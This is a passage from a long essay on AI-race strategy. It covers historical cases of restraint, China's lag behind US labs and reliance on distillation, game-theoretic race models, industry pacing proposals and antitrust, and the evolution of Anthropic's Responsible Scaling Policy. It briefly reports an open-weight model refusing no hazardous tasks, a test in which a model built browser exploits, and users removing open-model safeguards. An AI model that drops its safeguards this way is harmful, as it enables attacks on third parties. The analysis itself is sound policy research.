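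The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989.

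This history is weak evidence that unilateral restraint fails, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so Nixon's restraint did not cause it. Moscow probably did not believe him, either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports through double agents. If Moscow did not believe Nixon, we can learn little from the case about how a rival responds to restraint that it believes in.

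The Soviet case shows that "others will do it" can be true and still not justify taking part. The Soviet Union did the work on an enormous scale and with little care. An American programme would have added its own chance of a leak or a theft, and more research for others to copy, without replacing the Soviet programme or making it safer. By stopping, the United States probably lowered the total risk a little, even though the Soviet programme continued.

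### Buyers cut off from American arms

The arms trade offers more examples, because governments often suspend sales and researchers can see what the buyers do next. In 2019 Congress voted to halt weapons sales to the Saudi and Emirati governments, and the Trump administration replied that someone else would sell to them, according to Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth*. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) tests that claim against the experience of Pakistan and Turkey.

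Pakistan comes closer to supporting the administration's view. The United States cut off aid several times, notably over Pakistan's nuclear programme and military coups, and Pakistan bought more from China each time. But during the Cold War, China mostly supplied small arms and other simple equipment. Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union, the only other seller with weapons as advanced as America's, because changing sides would have been too difficult. It also made concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16 fighters flying. China now sells much more modern aircraft, but this replacement took decades to become available.

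After Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, the United States and its partners expelled it from the programme to build the F-35 fighter. Turkey then pressed the United States for more F-16s rather than turning to Russian jets, and left the Russian system switched off for fear of further sanctions. When it couldn't buy from the United States, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members, and several of them also suspended sales after Turkish operations in Syria.

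The Stimson Center explains that a new supplier's aircraft need different spare parts, training and maintenance, and may not work with the equipment a country already has. A buyer that switches can also lose the old supplier's help with weapons already in service, and any grants that paid for them. Rifles are easy to replace because factories all over the world make similar ones, but very few countries make advanced fighters. A total embargo is also more likely to drive a buyer away than a narrow suspension. Two cases are too few to show how often buyers switch, and the study calls for a larger statistical analysis. But they suggest that "someone else will" is a poor prediction for the first few years, at least for complicated weapons.

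The study also describes a tension in how American officials justify arms sales. They say the sales give them influence over buyers, which requires that buyers have no easy alternative. But they defend individual sales by saying that the buyer could easily get the weapons from another seller.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Sometimes scientists hold back before any rival has started. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of its molecules reversed. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that few natural predators could keep it in check. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence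 showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. Adamala gave up her own work towards mirror-image cells.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated in 2024 that a mirror-image bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would need a large investment. Under these conditions, the argument that someone else would build it anyway is weak. No company or army was close to succeeding, and chemists can make many useful mirror-image molecules without a living organism. If the few laboratories with the right skills refuse to do the work, they can therefore delay it a great deal and give others time to agree on rules.

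By late 2025 nobody had announced making a mirror-image bacterium, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but restraint was still voluntary. Scientists also disagreed about where to stop, particularly over the mirror-image ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror-image proteins. It could help produce long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror-image cell. The case is too recent to show that voluntary restraint lasts, especially once the work becomes cheap.

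### How far behind are the followers in AI?

China's best AI models are mostly *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough measure of China's distance from the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

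How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the cybersecurity gap for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably the better guide. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased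 models, in which case the true gap is longer.

The length of the delay depends on who stops. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top place on Epoch AI's index, with Google close behind. If Anthropic alone had stopped that month, the delay would have been close to zero, because OpenAI was already at the same level. If all the American companies had stopped, the delay would have depended on China's lag, which was a few months.

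The American lead is short compared with the slowdowns people are discussing. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Chinese developers' speed may depend on what the Americans do, but if it stayed the same, a delay of that size would use up much, and perhaps all, of the American lead.

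### Would the followers slow down too?

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A developer that relies on it needs somebody ahead to copy. Suppose a leader gains 12 points a year on some test and a follower stays three months behind. If the leader stops and the follower can keep the same pace alone, the follower catches up in three months and gains the next 12 points over the following year. The leader would have gained those points in one year, so stopping delays that level by three months. But if two-thirds of the follower's speed comes from copying, it gains only 4 points a year after catching up. The next 12 points then take three years, and the delay is more than two years.

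These two followers look the same while the leader keeps going, so a gap of 93 days measures how quickly China follows, not how quickly it would advance on its own.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and used them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from Alibaba. The same researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Developers that depend on those breakthroughs would slow down if the leading companies did.

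People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Washington wants to restrict distillation and Chinese companies want credit for their own work. If China keeps up mainly by copying, it would find it much harder to continue alone, which weakens arguments against slowing down that rely on China.

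Events in the autumn of 2026 offered a partial test of whether Chinese companies relied on copying. After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, they released little of note for about two months, which some observers took as proof that they did. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; 佘, 2026) offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 24 October, as a counterexample. It adds that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, credits the gains in the previous version, K3, to original design changes. Raschka's figures give this some support. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, while K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. If Kimi's progress came mainly from copying and the defences worked, one would expect the gap to have grown. But the test is weak, because Moonshot may have collected useful data before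 the defences improved, or found ways around them.

China would face other limits if it had to go on alone. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. But AI models increasingly help to build their successors, so a follower with good models of its own might speed up even with no one to copy. American developers also borrow from China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

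The evidence about how careful a replacement would be is more favourable to those who want to stay in the race. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hazardous cybersecurity and biology tasks that testers set it. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take their copies back or enforce safeguards on them. Bogaart and colleagues summarise a controlled test in which GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If models like these became the most capable in the world, the replacement would be much less careful than the companies that had stopped. But if one American company stops, its most likely replacement is another American company, and a company that stays in the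 race looks far less careful when compared with its American rivals.

### What would falsify the premise?

The claim that others will build the technology is false if a capable rival has the chance to do so and doesn't, or starts and gives up. Goudsmit found evidence of this kind in Strasbourg, but it is much easier to find for some technologies than for others. Soviet institutes hid a huge biological weapons programme for well over a decade, so a lack of visible activity proves little in biology. Nuclear tests are hard to hide, and the large data centres that train frontier models should be too, unless developers learn to train them with far less computing power.

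"About as soon" is a separate claim, and people can test it only if the leaders stop or the followers lose access to the leaders' work. On Raschka's index, the leading American model scored 368 in early December 2026 and the leading Chinese one 337. If every leading American developer paused and no Chinese model had passed 368 a year later, that would falsify the claim. If a Chinese model passed 368 within three or four months and Chinese progress continued at the old American pace, the claim would have passed a hard test. If progress slowed sharply just after a Chinese model passed 368, that would suggest that the followers could catch up but not lead. An easier test would be to keep blocking distillation and see whether the gap widens on private benchmarks over several model releases.

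The claim that a replacement would be less careful is the easiest to check, because no institution has to stop building first. Independent testers can give the same hazardous tasks to the institution's models and to those of its most likely replacement, and compare how well each company protects its models from theft. If the replacement did as well or better, the claim would be false. For an open-weight model, the safeguards would also have to withstand users' attempts to remove them.

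## Does a careful institution make a race safer by joining it?

In the worked example of the counterfactual test, a company whose own product carried a 5% risk had to cut its rival's risk from 20% to about 15% just to leave the world no worse off. A company that joins a race to make it safer therefore needs a good deal of influence over its rivals, as well as being careful itself. Amodei believes Anthropic has this influence. Some of his critics agree it has some influence, but think it also makes everyone go faster by competing so well.

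### Amodei's race to the top

When he helped found Anthropic, Amodei thought one careful company could reduce the risk from everyone's AI. Rivals could adopt the safety methods it published. Its good practices would attract talented people, and other companies would copy them to compete for that talent. Its published analyses of risk would help the public and governments oversee the industry. He concludes that the total risk could be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. The strong form of the replacement argument depends on this claim.

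His main evidence comes from recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly.

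Amodei says the race to the top does not require Anthropic to win by building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. His argument depends on whether the effect on standards outweighs the acceleration, but he does not estimate the size of either.

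Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. Since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still raise other companies' standards, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which may lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The practice would be just as useful, but a company that adopted it to please recruits might drop it when they lost interest. Recruits can also judge a published policy much more easily than whether staff follow it.

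### Why competition erodes safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

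Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, that level is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap shrinks to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

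More rivals raise the risk because they tend to bring the top two teams closer together. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three.

The authors were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know how far their rivals have progressed. A team that can see its rivals' capabilities knows how small a cut in safety would put it ahead, while a team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, has to accept a definite loss of safety for an uncertain gain in position. The following figures come from solving the model with enmity at its maximum of 1. The scale is artificial, so only the comparisons matter.

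| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, a third team that joins a two-team race therefore makes it more dangerous, even if it is as sensible as the others. No team is careful by nature, and one that refused to cut safety would lose unless it was well ahead. On this view, a careful company helps if it gains a wide lead and does harm if it becomes another close competitor. Anthropic shared first place with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, so it looks more like a close competitor.

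But the model leaves out the point Amodei relies on most, that companies can learn from one another. Suppose the third team publishes a method that halves the speed every team loses by taking precautions. The leader can then be twice as safe, up to the maximum, for the same loss of speed. With full information, the risk falls from 75% to about 53%, well below the 67% of the original two-team race. The newcomer would have to reduce the lost speed by about a quarter to bring the risk back to 67%. The model therefore counts against Amodei's argument, even if Anthropic behaves well, unless its published work makes precautions slow every company down much less.

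Secrecy may not be a good remedy for the danger of rivals knowing each other's capabilities. An article on the EA Forum warns that teams may become secretive if they learn that knowing less about each other is safer, and then find it harder to trust each other. Outside inspectors could partly avoid this problem by checking a company's precautions without telling its rivals how capable its models are.

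### When would a state rather pause?

The teams in that model can't pause together. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and ask which choice serves each state's own interest. The answer depends on four quantities:

- The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, where a safe win benefits the loser as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
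- The *cost of lost control*, C, compares the catastrophe with a safe win. If C is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, reflects doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, neither a lead nor a sprint does much to settle who wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a winner who paused has no chance of causing one. A state in this model can therefore pause and still win, so "pausing" is closer to very careful development than to a ban.

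Suppose two equally capable states have W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 5. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the formula in the appendix gives it a chance of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, where e is about 2.718 and 1.5 is the 15% risk divided by σ. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

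| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| A races | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

Each state does better to pause if the other pauses, and better to race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *Trust*, because either mutual pausing or mutual racing can last, depending on what each state expects of the other. With the same settings, each state races whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6 (*Preemption*), and pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9 (*Safe Harmony*). In the fourth outcome, *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. With a gap of 0.2, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

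The wide range between 1.6 and 8.9 shows why restraint is hard to start. If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12%. But if the rival is already racing, pausing only lowers that chance from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win and its system is just as dangerous. A state would have to fear catastrophe a great deal to give up most of its chance of winning for a reduction of three percentage points.

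A clear lead makes restraint easier here too. With the gap of 0.2, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome once C exceeds 3.6, compared with 8.9 for equal states. Greater uncertainty also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A company can't choose for a state, but it may influence how large politicians think C and W are. Roussel and colleagues believe that perceptions of C have risen since 2023, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Anthropic's own warnings have presumably contributed. But politicians also hear that the winner will dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority".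 A company that makes both arguments pushes governments both to hold back and to race.

### Is the race self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. The two assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

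If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Good American security would stop China from keeping up by stealing the work, but that would give China more reason to attack. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, which is when control is hardest. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, although the usual reason for racing is to protect democracy.

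Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. On this view, states could avoid the race if they could verify that others were holding back.

Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America does not. If it also regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning with a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. This could happen if a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway. The catastrophe is then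 just as likely whether or not a player races, so its size doesn't affect the choice.

Katzke and Futerman can accept most of this, since they agree that a state will race if it expects others to. The main disagreement is about whether rivals can verify each other's restraint. In 2024 they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks less likely now that the companies closest to building superintelligence sell their models to ordinary subscribers, though large data centres are still hard to hide.

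It is also unclear how determined the rival is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American company that speeds up because of China may help create the competitor it fears. The replacement argument assumes that taking part has no such effect.

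### What rivals copied, and what they hurried

The clearest recent case of one lab copying another is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman endorsed pacing two and a half hours after Amodei's essay appeared. By mid-November OpenAI had announced agreements with four outside groups, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

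In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and OpenAI soon joined its call for an international watchdog, Gizmodo reported. Several rivals also published safety policies after Anthropic did so in 2023, although companies have since revised theirs.

Anthropic acted first in these cases, but that does not prove it caused the others to act. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks before Amodei's essay. The Hugging Face incident had also shaken OpenAI that summer. Berkowitz adds that members of Congress were demanding action, and that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Any of these might have led OpenAI to invite evaluators in without Anthropic's example, though perhaps not as quickly or in a form so similar to Anthropic's.

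There is also evidence that companies hurry one another. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. The following February, Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots within a day of each other, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes leaps in the technology partly to competition to build more powerful models.

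Anthropic did not set off any of those rushes, and its restraint in 2022 counts in its favour. But that restraint does not seem to have slowed the field much, since OpenAI set the pace instead. By February 2025 Anthropic was itself opening new markets with Claude Code, a command-line programming agent, and OpenAI released a similar tool two months later. OpenAI might already have been planning one, but if recruits and customers can push rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices, they can probably push them to copy its products too.

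The practices that rivals have copied from Anthropic so far have slowed them little. Giving evaluators badges doesn't delay a launch unless the company acts on what they find. There is therefore good evidence that the race to the top spreads visible measures that barely slow a company, but little evidence that it spreads measures that slow it more, while the pressure to release sooner directly affects speed.

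### Changing the game by pacing

If competition pushes each company to go faster than it thinks wise, the companies could try to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace it. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a later slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. John Schulman, a signatory from the company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

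Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. The headline may be too gloomy, because a prisoner's dilemma would give each company a reason to cheat even if it expected the others to comply. Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A company that means this is in a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman suggest conditional promises like this one as a remedy.

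In September Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Companies would admit evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that even an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

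Other leaders replied the same day. Elon Musk, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted favourable regulation. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown could help preserve its lead. This is a good reason to let someone else set the terms, but it does not show that slowing down would be a mistake.

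American competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look very much like such an agreement. A company that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. But the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

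Safety might not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In a case Felstead describes, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. He thinks a court might treat catastrophic risk differently, but that the prospect of years of litigation would deter companies anyway. Congress could largely solve the problem by requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because they would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

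The first lawsuit came six days later, on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company doing so on its own. Judging by the models, slowing down together is more likely to work.

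Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Altman says that OpenAI can work on safety without one. He is clearly right about evaluators, whom each company can invite separately, but a shared limit on speed is the kind of agreement that worries Felstead. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so Europe offers no easier route.

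In November Amodei asked for laws covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. Laws would bind rivals too and avoid the antitrust problem. He also announced voluntary steps, including a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. He estimates that postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

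Lifland's larger objection to a domestic slowdown is that America's lead over China is far too short. Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. But he thinks the most useful gain would be an extra year or two, about four to eight times the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December. A domestic slowdown could gain that much time only if Chinese developers also slowed, perhaps because they had less to copy or fewer advanced chips. Otherwise Amodei's plan, like Lifland's, depends on an agreement with China.

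### What would show these claims to be false?

Amodei's 14-day wait is a good test of the race to the top, the claim that rivals adopt the precautions leading companies take, because it slows Anthropic down and Anthropic has started it alone. If Anthropic kept up the wait through 2027 while staying near the front, and no rival adopted a comparable delay, that would falsify the claim, at least for burdensome precautions. If OpenAI and Google both adopted one before any law required it, critics would have to take the claim much more seriously. If companies that don't compete with Anthropic for staff or customers copy its practices as quickly as those that do, that competition is probably not the reason for the copying.

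Embedded evaluators could measure the acceleration that Amodei admits by recording how long each company tests a model between the end of training and its release. If rivals regularly cut their testing short after Anthropic launched a stronger model, this would disprove the premise that Anthropic's participation does not make others more careless. Anthropic would then have to show that the benefits of its published safety work outweighed the harm from the lost testing.

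The employees' letter rests on the premise that a company can't slow down alone without serious harm to itself. That premise would be false if a leading company slowed down for several months and kept its staff, customers and position. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company still shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. This suggests that a leading company can withstand at least some delay, although a short pause after an accident is a much weaker test than a long voluntary one.

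## Can a promise to stop justify carrying on?

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept its place among the leaders. A promise to stop is more believable from a company that can pause without falling behind, and the conditional-safeguards argument depends on such a promise.

In its strongest form, the argument is that early versions of a dangerous technology usually can't do much harm, and building them produces evidence that nobody could get by thinking alone, such as which safeguards fail and how. On this reasoning, an institution that proceeds carefully can still stop later, while one that refuses to start loses both the evidence and the benefits, perhaps for fear of a danger that never comes. Doctors reason this way when they give a new drug to a few volunteers before giving it to thousands. America's Catholic bishops reasoned somewhat similarly in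 1983, when they accepted nuclear deterrence on strict conditions.

A well-run drug trial shows what a promise to stop requires. Researchers write down in advance which results would end the trial, and they measure outcomes that would reveal harm. A committee with no stake in the drug reviews the results during the trial, and the sponsor accepts from the start that it may lose its investment. An AI company likewise needs to set its stopping conditions in advance, use tests that can detect them, have someone who doesn't profit from the answer judge the results, and be willing to accept the losses from stopping.

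Suppose some work has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if nobody stops it. Tests would reveal the danger in time in 90% of those cases, and the institution would then stop 80% of the time. It would avert 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the catastrophes, and the risk would fall to 2.8%. If money and rivalry led it to stop only 30% of the time after such a warning, the risk would be 7.3%, and even a perfect test would only bring it down to 7%.

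Stopping also has to remove the danger. A company can do that by switching off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a framework and that eleven others have followed. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance at helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and promised to pause if it couldn't put the next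 set in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that a clause in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its protections if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to press the American government to regulate.

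When Anthropic revised the policy, it also reported some small breaches in its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of other rounds. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that none of this had created much risk. The new version allowed six months between rounds instead of three and no longer set a fixed margin. Anthropic had a fair reason for the longer interval, since rushing makes tests worse, but it was also relaxing a rule it had found hard to keep.

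In May 2025 the policy did make Anthropic act. The company could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 protections without waiting for proof. These include tighter security and *classifiers*, separate AI systems that scan requests and answers for dangerous content and block it. Anthropic later said it had managed this at reasonable cost.

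Eight days before the activation, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that it was more worried about large numbers of people getting access to one without safeguards. This is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

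### Why Anthropic withdrew the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer included the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.
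- Governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

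Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

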